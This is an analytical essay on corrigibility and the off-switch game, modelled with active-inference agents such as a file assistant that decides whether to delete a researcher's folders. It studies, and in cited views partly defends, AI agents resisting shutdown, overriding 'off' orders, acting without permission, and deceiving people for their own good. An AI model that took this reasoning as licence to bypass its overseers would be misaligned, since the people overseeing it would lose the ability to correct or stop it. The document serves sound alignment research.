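An assistant that stays on the job will usually see what happens after it deletes a folder. If the researcher carries on happily, she wanted it gone. If she comes looking for her drafts, she didn't. Suppose the assistant always finds out in this way. Acting then resolves all its uncertainty about her wishes, so no question can teach it more:

$$-G(\text{act}) = \kappa(2p-1) + h(p)$$

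Waiting also becomes more informative, because if she says "proceed", the assistant will see the outcome of that deletion too. But if she says "off", the folder stays where it is, and the assistant never learns whether she was right to stop it. Its expected uncertainty after waiting is (1 − q) h(r), where 1 − q is the chance of hearing "off" and r = pε/(1 − q) is the chance that the action was good after all, given that she stopped it. So

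$$-G(\text{wait}) = \kappa(p-\varepsilon) + h(p) - (1-q)\,h(r)$$

If the researcher never makes mistakes, r is zero. Acting and waiting then teach the assistant equally much, and it still prefers to wait because waiting prevents bad deletions. If she does make mistakes, acting teaches it more. With κ = 1 and a 5 per cent error rate, the scores are:

| Confidence p | Act and see | Wait, and see if allowed | Best policy |
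|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.12 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.09 | Act |
| 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.00 | Act |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Act |

At 90 per cent confidence, the assistant now deletes the folder without asking, although asking would be better for the researcher by 0.05. It does this to avoid the chance of being stopped and never finding out. The point at which it stops deferring falls to about 85 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for an agent with no curiosity.

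So epistemic value can either increase or reduce deference. It favours asking when the researcher is the assistant's only source of information, but it can favour acting when the consequences are a better source. They are a better source in many real tasks, since an agent that writes code or sends messages will often see the results.

The effect is starker when nobody is there to ask. Suppose the researcher is away and the assistant has to choose between deleting the folder and switching itself off. At 30 per cent confidence, deleting has an expected utility of −0.4 for her, but it would give the assistant 0.61 nats of information. The total is 0.21, which is higher than the zero for switching itself off. To find out whether she needs the folder, the assistant would delete it even though she probably does. With κ = 1, it would do this at any confidence above about 23 per cent. A designer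 could prevent it in this example with a stronger preference against harming her, but would have to know about the problem.

Some versions of active inference add a further reason to experiment. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) gives a form of G with separate terms for learning about hidden states and learning about the model's parameters. For the assistant, a hidden state might be whether the researcher wants this folder, and a parameter might be how often she wants old folders kept. The assistant could then value a deletion for what it reveals about hundreds of later ones.

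Torresan and colleagues used terms like these in a small navigation experiment. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid without knowing at first where each move would take them. Agents with a preferred position for every step did best, but they learned less about the grid than agents with only a final goal, which made more mistakes and eventually found all six routes. Mistakes in a simulated grid harm nobody, but an assistant that explored a person's files in the same way would harm her as it learned.

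### Which form of expected free energy to use

All these scores add pragmatic value to epistemic value. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) compares this form with three others in use. Measuring risk over observations and adding ambiguity gives exactly the same number. Measuring risk over hidden states and adding ambiguity gives a different number, which is an upper bound on the G used here and contains an entropy term that favours policies leading to a wide variety of states.

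That term would change the off-switch game. If the designer measured risk over how the researcher fares, acting would gain a bonus of h(p) just because its result is uncertain. At 90 per cent confidence the bonus is 0.33 nats. The assistant would get it even if it never saw the result, so acting without watching the result would score the same as acting and watching. Two designers could both say that their agents minimise expected free energy and still disagree about when the agents should defer.

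The first version of the two-state case, in which the assistant learns nothing from acting, also departs slightly from the usual formula, because it scores how the researcher fares even though the assistant never observes this. When the assistant does see the result, how the researcher fares is an ordinary observation and the formula applies unchanged.

Champion and colleagues show that when observations are noisy, an agent can't have just any preferences over them if all four forms are to come from one definition. In their example, one state produces a certain observation 60 per cent of the time and the other produces it 40 per cent of the time. An agent can't consistently prefer to see that observation 80 per cent of the time, because no mixture of the two states could produce it that often. Solving for the preferred probabilities of the states gives 2 and −1, which aren't valid probabilities.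 The same limit would apply to an assistant that judged the researcher's satisfaction by an unreliable thumbs-up.

### Information for its own sake

Epistemic value differs from the value of information in decision theory, the quantity in Good's theorem. The value of information is zero when no possible observation would change the agent's choice. Epistemic value is positive whenever the agent expects its beliefs to change, even if its choice would stay the same.

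In the two-state game, with p at one half or more, an answer that the assistant is free to use or ignore has a decision-theoretic value of 1 − p − ε, or zero if that is negative. For a researcher who makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the value is 0.35 at 60 per cent confidence, 0.05 at 90 per cent and zero at 97 per cent. Even after hearing her say "off", an assistant that was 97 per cent confident would still think there was a 63 per cent chance that she wanted the folder gone, so her answer couldn't change its decision. The assistant waits because the answer still carries 0.07 nats of information.

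Epistemic value has a practical use despite this mismatch. A standard active inference agent compares fixed sequences of actions, which *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) calls open-loop planning. Such an agent might compare "ask, then delete" with "ask, then stop". The answer doesn't affect what comes next in either plan, so asking appears to have no practical benefit. Epistemic value gives the agent a reason to ask anyway, and the agent can make a new plan once it hears the answer.

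Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, correcting an open-loop planner by adding epistemic value gives a tighter bound on how much reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. One assumption is that each step provides at least 2 nats of information. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most 0.69 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the off-switch game.

The correction may not be needed in this game. When the assistant waits, the researcher decides what happens to the folder, so the pragmatic value κ(p − ε) already includes the benefit of what she knows, and I is added on top of that. Wei describes a similar surplus in *sophisticated inference*, a version of active inference in which the agent plans for how its beliefs will change after each observation. The agent has already counted the practical benefit of learning, and the epistemic term can "distract" it into collecting more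 information than the task requires.

If κ is large enough, the surplus hardly matters. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that a standard agent with exact beliefs maximises reward over a single step in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences. In the off-switch game, such an agent would go back to deferring only between ε and 1 − ε. Over longer tasks, the standard one-step method can fall short of the best policy. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses active inference to adapt experiments to their participants in real time. Its method plans one step ahead, which generally earns less reward than planning further ahead but is fast enough to run during the experiment.

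For deference, the more serious problem is that epistemic value rewards the assistant for hearing the researcher's answer, whether or not it obeys. The three-move game doesn't show this, because the assistant can hear her answer only by letting it decide the matter. Suppose the assistant has a fourth option, to ask her and then decide for itself. At 97 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent error rate, it would delete the folder even if she said "off". This option therefore has the pragmatic value of acting, 0.94, plus the 0.07 nats in her answer, for a total of 1.01. Waiting for her decision scores 0.99, so the assistant would choose the fourth option.

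## Is uncertainty enough to secure deference while it lasts?

The two-state game makes deference easy because the researcher knows everything relevant to her decision, she answers once, and her answer carries no penalty. If any of these conditions fails, an assistant can stop deferring even though it is unsure what she wants and its doubt matches the evidence. The papers that relax these conditions don't use active inference, so the scores in nats below are new calculations, with κ = 1 unless another value is given.

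### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The researcher knows which projects she will return to, and the assistant may know that a folder holds the only copy of some data. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds this kind of private knowledge to the game. The human and the AI each observe something about the state of the world, and neither sees what the other has observed. The moves and the shared payoff are the same as before. The human is rational, meaning she makes the best choice she can with what she knows.

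In their main example, a person wants some files deleted. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on just one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
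| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, her best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. This gives an expected payoff of 1. But with legacy code, she refuses when it would work and agrees when it would fail. The AI does better to run legacy code without asking and wait only with modern code, which raises the expected payoff to 1.75, higher than with any other pair of strategies.

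The AI is as unsure as it could be in this example, with a 50 per cent chance that running the code is good whichever type it has. It still bypasses a rational person half the time.

In the active inference version, private information changes the observation model, the part that links the person's decision to what is good for her. A single error rate ε no longer describes her, because her decision is always wrong with legacy code and always right with modern code. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* can represent this, since it treats a person who errs as a rational one who sometimes maximises the opposite of her own utility. In its terms, a person answering about legacy code would count as completely "anti-rational", although her reasoning is faultless.

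Epistemic value doesn't fix the problem. With legacy code, acting scores 1 and waiting scores 0.19, which is a pragmatic value of −0.5 plus 0.69 nats for learning from her answer which system she has. If κ were below about 0.46, the agent would wait, but only to learn which system she has, and it would expect her answer to be wrong.

The AI could tell her which type of code it has and then always wait, which would raise the expected payoff to 2. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows, as in the original off-switch game, some optimal strategy has the AI always waiting. If the human's observation adds nothing to what the AI knows, some optimal strategy has it never waiting.

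Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the person sees only the first digit, but runs one type of code without asking if she sees the full version number. With the full number, she approves code on version 1.1, because the other type works well there. The first type does harm on 1.1, so she becomes a worse judge of it. The expected payoff still rises from 1 to 4/3.

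Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. An AI that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks the programmer unless there are many, but one that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few.

Communication has a similarly uneven effect on deference. In one of their games, the AI has three possible observations, two of which are rare but high-stakes. When it can't send messages, it always waits. When it can choose between two messages, it uses them to distinguish the rare cases and acts alone in the common one, so the chance that it waits can be made arbitrarily small. With three messages, it can report exactly what it saw, and it always waits again. The expected payoff rises at each step, from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25.

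These strategies can count as failures even though they maximise the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it could be harmful. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the same game but tries to secure corrigibility through the choice of utilities.

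### When there is more work to do

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes other assumptions of the off-switch game, starting with the assumption that it lasts only one round. The robot now has 100 rounds, and in each it can take action a, which is worth −1 to the human, or action b, which is worth +1, but it doesn't know these values. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. She can't force it to, so the robot must choose whether to obey.

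When the person orders the robot to switch off, it learns that *a* is bad but stays on. It would gain nothing by staying on in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to skip the rest of this round and propose *b* in the next.

Freedman and Gleave can restore obedience by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that no other action is worth taking either, so it has no reason to stay on.

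Extra rounds lengthen an active inference agent's planning horizon. Switching off still scores 0, but the agent now gives up the pragmatic and epistemic value of every remaining round by doing so. The epistemic value can undo the repair. Suppose the assistant is 50 per cent confident that it should delete the last folder on its list, proposes to do so, and hears "off" from a researcher who is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Its confidence drops to 5 per cent. Asking again has a pragmatic value of zero, because the expected benefit of a correct approval equals the expected harm of a mistaken one, so a utility maximiser would be indifferent between asking again and switching off. But if the researcher's mistakes are independent, a second answer provides 0.12 nats of expected information. The active inference agent therefore asks again, and switches off only if she repeats "off".

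The planning method also matters. With the open-loop planning described in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, an agent can't adopt "propose, and switch off if she says so" as a plan, so it decides what to do about her order after hearing it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes several methods that can handle such conditional plans, including a search through a tree of possible future beliefs. An agent using one of them could plan to obey, but it could also calculate everything it would lose by obeying.

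Longer plans are also harder for people to judge. In Freedman and Gleave's example, a person approves a good plan 90 per cent of the time and mistakenly shuts the robot off the other 10 per cent. Only mistakes like these give the robot a reason to bypass her. If a person wrongly stops 10 per cent of good actions but never allows a bad one, and gains and losses are equal in size, Wängberg and colleagues' condition implies that a utility maximiser acts alone once it is more than about 91 per cent confident that an action is good. If she instead allowed 10 per cent of bad actions but never stopped a good one, it would have no reason to bypass her, however confident it was, because acting alone would not prevent those bad actions.

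Freedman and Gleave suggest asking people only about small steps that they can judge easily. In the active inference model, this keeps ε low. But a commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubts that small steps are always easier to judge. For example, a person who approved each bit sent over an internet connection would have little idea what the whole message would do.

### When asking costs something

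Asking about every small step also takes up a lot of the person's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be close to useless. A robot that takes its owner's time into account will sometimes act without asking, even when it is unsure. *The Oversight Game* (2025) starts from the limited supply of human attention and studies when to use it, without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

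The active inference version subtracts the burden of answering a question from the score for waiting. Suppose that burden is 0.1, a tenth of what a good deletion is worth to the researcher, and she never makes mistakes. A utility maximiser would stop asking at 90 per cent confidence. If her answer is the active inference agent's only source of information, it would keep asking up to about 98.4 per cent, so between those levels it would interrupt her with questions that aren't worth her time. If it will see the result of the deletion anyway, asking gives it no more information than acting, so it also stops asking at 90 per cent.

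Freedman and Gleave argue for treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, because an assistant that always asks would be unbearable. They note that their robots, when not corrigible, usually pause or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. They take this as a sign that corrigibility "may fail gracefully", and call for research on how much of it is enough. In a comment on the post, Gleave prefers a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated.

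The commenter who raised the internet example is less hopeful. They think a CIRL agent lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, but that people may also need to correct how it forms those beliefs.

Curiosity is another reason to doubt that an active inference agent would fail gracefully. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent confident that the researcher wants a folder deleted, and she says "off". If she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, its confidence falls only to 32 per cent. Deleting the folder now has an expected utility for her of −0.36. But if the assistant would see the result, it would also gain 0.63 nats of information, so deleting scores 0.27 and switching off scores 0. Asking her again would score higher still, but if she has gone home and nothing physically prevents the deletion, the assistant deletes the folder despite her instruction.

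### Whether the agent wants to know

The argument for deference also assumes that the agent wants the person's answer. Neth questions two conditions in Good's theorem, that the agent maximises expected utility and that it is certain to update by Bayes' rule (*conditionalisation*).

Some decision theories drop the condition about expected utility. For example, risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability. Such an agent may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. Neth thinks designers might reasonably build AI systems this way, since many people share this attitude to risk.

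The condition about updating is hard to meet because exact conditionalisation can require an impractical amount of computation, and even approximating it can be intractable. An advanced agent would also know that it is a physical system that can malfunction. Suppose the researcher is always right, but the assistant expects to misinterpret her answer with probability δ and then act on the misinterpretation. The expected utility of listening is p − δ, compared with 2p − 1 for acting at once. At 90 per cent confidence, the assistant does better not to listen if δ is above 10 per cent. For any δ above zero, listening makes things worse once p exceeds 1 − δ. This fits Neth's general claim that if an expected utility maximiser has any doubt about whether it will conditionalise, there is some situation where it should refuse information.

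An active inference agent values information by construction. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that if it had no prior preferences, minimising expected free energy (G) would amount to seeking information. Good's theorem doesn't cover such an agent, but a similar result holds when G is minus the sum of pragmatic and epistemic value. If the agent loses nothing by hearing an answer and can still take any action afterwards, it could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The pragmatic value would then be the same on average, and the agent would learn at least as much from the answer and the outcome together as from the outcome alone. So listening never raises G, as long as the agent updates correctly.

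The argument works only if the agent counts the information it gains from the answer. Wei shows that adding information gain makes an agent's reward concave in its beliefs, so sharper beliefs are no longer guaranteed to be worth more. For example, at 90 per cent confidence, deleting the folder and seeing the result scores 1.13. An assistant that had already heard the truth would average 0.90, because it would have nothing left to learn. Counting the 0.33 nats of information in the answer raises that average to 1.23, which is higher than the score for deleting.

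Da Costa and colleagues describe active inference agents as risk-averse. Some forms of risk aversion lead agents to refuse information, but this one doesn't undermine the argument for listening, because the agent still weights the penalty for each bad outcome by its ordinary probability.

Whether uncertainty secures deference depends on how the designer writes the objective. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) analyses a version in which G is the entropy of future observations minus the information they provide. This agent prefers observations that are both informative and predictable. In the off-switch game, the researcher's answer has entropy h(q) and provides h(q) − h(ε) nats of information, so on these terms alone asking scores −h(ε). The agent therefore gains nothing by asking if she never makes mistakes. If she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, asking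 scores −0.20 nats, and the agent would prefer not to ask.

Neth's worry about updating is more serious for active inference agents, because they usually only approximate Bayes' rule. Wei sets this aside by assuming that they update exactly. The standard calculation of G also assumes that the agent's future updates will be exact, so the agent acts as if it were certain to update correctly. It will therefore keep listening, but it may learn the wrong thing. An agent that modelled its own errors could find, like the assistant with a high δ, that it does better not to ask.

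An agent that always listens to a person may still not obey, and in Neth's hotel example a small doubt about the person's answer is enough. The agent, Rob, is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, and he stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2 per cent. Her answer could mislead him because he mishears it, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth doesn't think designers can solve this by making an AI ignore these possibilities, since it would then understand people too poorly to be useful.

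If answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its prior beliefs about Alice's preferences. Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, but Neth suggests that these prior beliefs are just as hard to specify. In a higher-stakes case, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is fairly confident that people would accept this and slightly doubts that their answers would be reliable, so it goes ahead without asking. An active inference agent in Rob's place could have another reason to go ahead, because it would learn from people's reactions whether they had wanted an orange sky.

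## What happens to deference as the agent learns what people want?

As an agent learns about people, it becomes less uncertain about what they want, and the argument from uncertainty must also hold when that happens. Critics doubt that it can, an objection they call *fully updated deference*. They argue that if an agent defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it has a better option, which is to learn what they know and then act without them.

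### Why an uncertain agent might avoid shutdown

The fullest statement of the objection is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on an AI alignment reference site. It describes an AI whose designers have left it unsure of its own utility function and made it believe that people know more about the right function than it does. They hope the AI will then accept shutdown because it may be aiming at the wrong thing, which is also why people want to shut it down.

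In the article's example, the AI thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is right, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right. If U₂ is right, for instance, the AI expects people working without it to bring about an outcome that scores fairly well on U₂.

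The AI leans towards U₁ and starts to pursue it, and its programmers walk over to the shutdown button. They wouldn't do this if U₁ were right, so the AI drops U₁ and splits its belief evenly between U₂ and U₃. Suppose, for illustration, that fully achieving the right function is worth 100 and achieving a wrong one is worth 0. Suppose also that the best compromise between U₂ and U₃ is worth 60 whichever is right, and that people working alone would reach 70.

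| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing U₁ | 0 |
| Commits to U₂, or commits to U₃ | 50 |
| Pursues the compromise | 60 |
| Shuts down and leaves the rest to people | 70 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which function is right, then pursues it | up to 100 |

If the last row weren't available, the AI would shut down. It would do so even though it is better than people at getting things done, because they know what to aim for. The general condition is

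$$\tfrac12 U_2(u_{mix}) + \tfrac12 U_3(u_{mix}) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

where u_mix is the outcome of the best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were right. The condition can fail when compromises are easy. If the only question is whether paperclips or staples are valuable, a universe with half of each probably beats anything people would do. With a very wide range of possible functions, compromises get worse and people's knowledge counts for more.

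The option in the last row removes that advantage. The AI can watch people, question them and read what they have written, and once it knows the right function, it no longer needs them. With these numbers, its best choice is to avoid shutdown if it expects to identify the right function more than 70 per cent of the time.

The AI can reach this conclusion before it has learned anything. It can't tell in advance which utility function it will settle on, because it would then already believe in that function, but it can predict that it will know more than it does now. Arbital therefore predicts that a sufficiently intelligent AI of this kind will be no more corrigible than one with a fixed utility function. The AI would also have a reason to resist attempts by its programmers to change how it interprets evidence, because a new rule might lead it to a different function.

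The same option is open to the file assistant. Suppose again that an "off" from the researcher has cut its confidence that she wants a folder deleted from 90 to 32 per cent. The assistant could switch itself off, for a score of 0. Or it could ignore the order, search her email, and delete the folder only if the email shows that she wants it gone. If the email always reveals what she wants, this second option has an expected utility for her of 0.32 and provides 0.63 nats of information, for a total score of 0.95 with κ = 1. A utility maximiser would also ignore the order, because 0.32 is more than 0, but about two thirds of the active inference agent's score comes from curiosity.

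### How few answers it takes

The two-state game can also show how much the assistant has to learn before it stops deferring. (The calculations from here on are again new, with κ = 1.) Suppose the researcher wants either to delete all drafts from finished projects or to keep them all. The assistant goes through the folders of drafts one at a time, starting at 50 per cent confidence that she wants them deleted. She has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong about each folder. Each "proceed" therefore multiplies the odds that she wants the drafts deleted by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each "off" divides them by 19.

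| Approvals so far | Confidence | Nats in her next answer | Utility maximiser | Active inference, learning only from her | Active inference, seeing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | Indifferent | Waits | Acts |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.007 | Acts | Acts | Acts |

One approval raises the assistant's confidence to exactly the 95 per cent limit for a utility maximiser, and a second raises it above that limit. If the assistant learns only from her answers, curiosity makes it wait for the second approval, but if it sees the results of its deletions, it stops waiting after the first.

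A more reliable researcher wouldn't make the deference last longer. If she were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a utility maximiser would defer up to 99 per cent confidence, but a single approval from her would raise its confidence from 50 to 99 per cent. As long as she is right more often than not, a utility maximiser that starts at any level of confidence at which it defers will stop deferring after two approvals in a row, and will switch itself off without asking after two refusals in a row.

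An assistant that plans ahead has some reason to ask more often, because a mistaken belief about the drafts would affect every later folder, but this doesn't lead to many extra questions. After three approvals, the chance that she wants to keep the drafts is about 1 in 7,000. With 100 folders left, even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth only about 0.015 to her, less than the 0.05 she would lose if the assistant let her decide about one more folder.

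*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to almost the same two numbers, the chance that the human prefers the action and the chance that she acts rationally. The agent must choose between trusting its own belief and trusting her. Learning makes its belief more accurate but doesn't improve her judgement, so the agent eventually trusts its belief over her. A contributor to the forum thread *Is CIRL a promising agenda* similarly argues that once a CIRL agent has learned a lot from a person, it will probably stop treating her as a source of new information and then stop deferring.

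Her refusals also have less effect as her approvals accumulate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats a request to shut down as a credible signal of what a person wants, and argues that an agent that cares about that person's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent about evading the request. An "off" is a credible signal in the two-state game too, since it divides the odds by 19. But after two approvals, it only lowers the assistant's confidence back to 95 per cent. After ten approvals, she would have to say "off" ten times to restore even odds, and an assistant that could decide for itself would keep deleting folders until then.

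### Learning without asking

The assistant may not need her answers if it can learn what she wants in other ways. *The Off-Switch Game* notes that its result depends on the off switch being the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot has other sources, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* lists the absence of other sources as a further condition on the result.

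Suppose the assistant can read a log of the files the researcher has opened, and that the log indicates the wrong choice 2 per cent of the time. If the assistant bypasses her and follows the log, the expected utility is p − 0.02, compared with p − 0.05 if it waits for her decision. Following the log is better at every level of confidence, including 50 per cent, where the assistant is most unsure.

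Epistemic value widens the gap between following the log and waiting for her. At 50 per cent confidence, the log provides 0.60 nats and her decision provides 0.49, so following the log scores 1.08 and waiting scores 0.94. The assistant could also read the log first and then decide whether to ask her. If the log indicates that she wants the folder gone, the assistant's confidence rises to 98 per cent, which is too high for a utility maximiser to defer. An active inference agent that never sees the results of its actions would still wait for her, because her decision would give it another 0.05 nats.

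Several unreliable sources can together be as informative as one reliable source. If four independent clues agree, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, they will raise the assistant's confidence from 50 to 97 per cent. An assistant that reads a person's messages and watches her work will pick up clues like these even if it never asks her anything.

### What active inference adds

An active inference agent values information for its own sake, so it removes the uncertainty that makes it defer. It will favour the question, log or experiment from which it expects to learn most about her. In the example of the drafts, an assistant that sees results deletes the second folder on its own and learns from the result what she wants. If she did want the drafts gone, it then has no reason to consult her about the rest.

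Da Costa and colleagues accept a version of this outcome for "empathetic" agents, which model other people's mental states. They illustrate it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law says that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey orders unless this conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others.

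They define a person's well-being as ln P(d), where P is her generative model and d is the data she has received. Harm is minus that quantity. So a person does well when what she experiences fits her model, which includes how she thinks things ought to go. To build in the First Law, they remove everything from expected free energy except her harm, H:

$$G = D_{KL}\big(Q(H\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(H\mid C)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o\mid H)\big]$$

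These are the usual risk and ambiguity terms, applied only to how she is doing. The agent's prior preferences favour low values of H.

This formula doesn't include obedience, but Da Costa and colleagues expect the agent to learn it, because people are worse off, in this technical sense, when a robot disobeys them. The agent would also learn to protect itself, since it has to exist to help. But they note that such an agent would do whatever makes people better off, without their knowledge if necessary, and "even if these explicitly order otherwise".

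A rough calculation suggests how far learned obedience would go. Suppose the researcher expects her assistant to obey an order with probability 0.99. Obedience then surprises her by only 0.01 nats, while disobedience adds about 4.6 nats to her surprise. The assistant will obey unless it expects disobedience to spare her more surprise than that elsewhere. It will seldom be confident of so large a benefit while it knows little about her, but it will be confident more often as its model of her improves.

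The definition also counts only the data that reach her. If she never notices that the assistant disobeyed, her data stay the same, so by this definition the disobedience itself makes her no worse off. An agent with a good model of her can predict which orders it could ignore without her noticing. Da Costa and colleagues see a related danger, that a benevolent agent may deceive people for their own good, and compare such deception to a white lie.

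They tentatively suggest limiting what empathetic agents can do until the agents understand well enough what is good for people. This would help with a curious, ignorant agent, like the assistant that deletes a folder at 30 per cent confidence to see what happens. But the limit would end at about the same time as the agent's deference. They also don't propose a test for when an agent understands enough, which someone would have to judge independently. They describe the laws only as a thought experiment.

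### Doubt that nobody can resolve

The agent defers less as it learns, and Arbital explains why a designer can't prevent this by giving it a doubt that learning won't resolve. The AI in the example has a reason to shut down only if it believes that people's behaviour depends on which utility function is right, but then it can work out the right function by watching them. If people would instead behave the same way whichever function was right, and this behaviour scored well on all of them, the AI could do something similar itself, and probably do it better.

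The designer could go further and give the AI a doubt that no observation bears on. At some point the AI would conclude that it had learned all it could, and would act on the average of the remaining possibilities:

$$U_{avg} = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i$$

An AI that gives U₂ and U₃ equal odds and can never learn which is right therefore behaves exactly like an AI that is certain its goal is half U₂ and half U₃. *The Off-Switch Game* notes the same thing about Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice. An agent that can't learn more about its reward function can replace the uncertain rewards with their averages and behave no differently.

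An active inference agent gets no epistemic value from this kind of doubt either, because it doesn't expect to learn anything about it. Suppose the drafts will be useful only if a journal reopens an old dispute about the researcher's work. She has no idea whether it will, so her decision is no better than a coin toss. An assistant that is 60 per cent confident that deleting the folder is right has 0.67 nats of uncertainty, but her decision wouldn't reduce it. Acting scores 0.2 and waiting scores 0.1.

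So the assistant has a reason to defer to the researcher only while it has uncertainty she could reduce, and each informative answer she gives reduces that uncertainty.

Arbital suggests that a lasting solution might need an agent that believes its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer, even after accounting for this belief, and that people will do better. It is hard to see how an ordinary Bayesian agent could believe this, because it would update on any evidence of its error and then trust the result. Arbital compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a person must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told them that whichever they choose will be wrong. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but it isn't clear that any of them would give an AI a reason to shut down.

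### When losing deference does no harm

If the assistant has learned the researcher's wishes correctly, she may be glad that it has stopped asking. Suppose it is 99.7 per cent confident and its confidence matches the evidence. Over 1,000 decisions like this, acting alone would be worth about 994 to her and waiting about 947, because nineteen out of twenty of her refusals would be mistakes.

Some supporters of assistance games therefore see nothing wrong with an agent that eventually stops deferring. One contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda* just wants an AI that does good things and not bad things, and doesn't think a fully updated agent needs to defer. Others point out that loving parents wouldn't kill themselves because their angry toddler wished them dead. They also expect a capable AI to be in no hurry to finish learning. An AI with a billion years ahead of it could reasonably spend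 a thousand of them on one question about human values if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer would double the value of everything it did afterwards.

On this view, people would be worse off if they shut down an AI that resists shutdown because it correctly expects to do better than they would. If the AI is mistaken, a more capable one should be less likely to make the same mistake.

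The critics answer that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the rule the designer gave the AI for interpreting evidence about people. If that rule leads to the wrong values, a more capable AI will arrive at them sooner. Many researchers want corrigibility because they expect to get value learning wrong and want to be able to correct the result. Uncertainty doesn't give them that ability, because the deference it produces ends when the AI finishes learning, even if it has learned the wrong values.

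Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) follows this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raises the objection, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, defends assistance games. Alexander imagines an AI that has come to want a universe full of paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that they would be sure to use the right colour if it let them take over. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about human preferences and learned from people's answers, but it was uncertain only about the colour.

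Russell objects that an AI could end up like this only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in a few colours. If the AI settled on values just 0.1 per cent worse than the true ones, people would still get 99.9 per cent of what was possible, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky doubts that any learning rule anyone can now state would get nearly that close. Yudkowsky also thinks that a perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust to act alone, but that still wouldn't let them switch it off.

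They also disagree about whether the AI would avoid shutdown in order to learn. Russell points out that continuing to observe people is an action they may object to, for example if the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, it should ask first and let them decide. That works if people never make mistakes, but if the researcher is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the stakes are the same as for deleting a folder, a utility maximiser stops asking for permission to watch her once it is more than 95 per cent confident that watching is harmless.

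Yudkowsky adds that an AI stops exploring before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. He says it can predict this and will protect itself in the meantime. The drafts example supports his first claim. After three approvals, the assistant still has a small doubt about what the researcher wants, but with 100 folders left it isn't worth asking her again.

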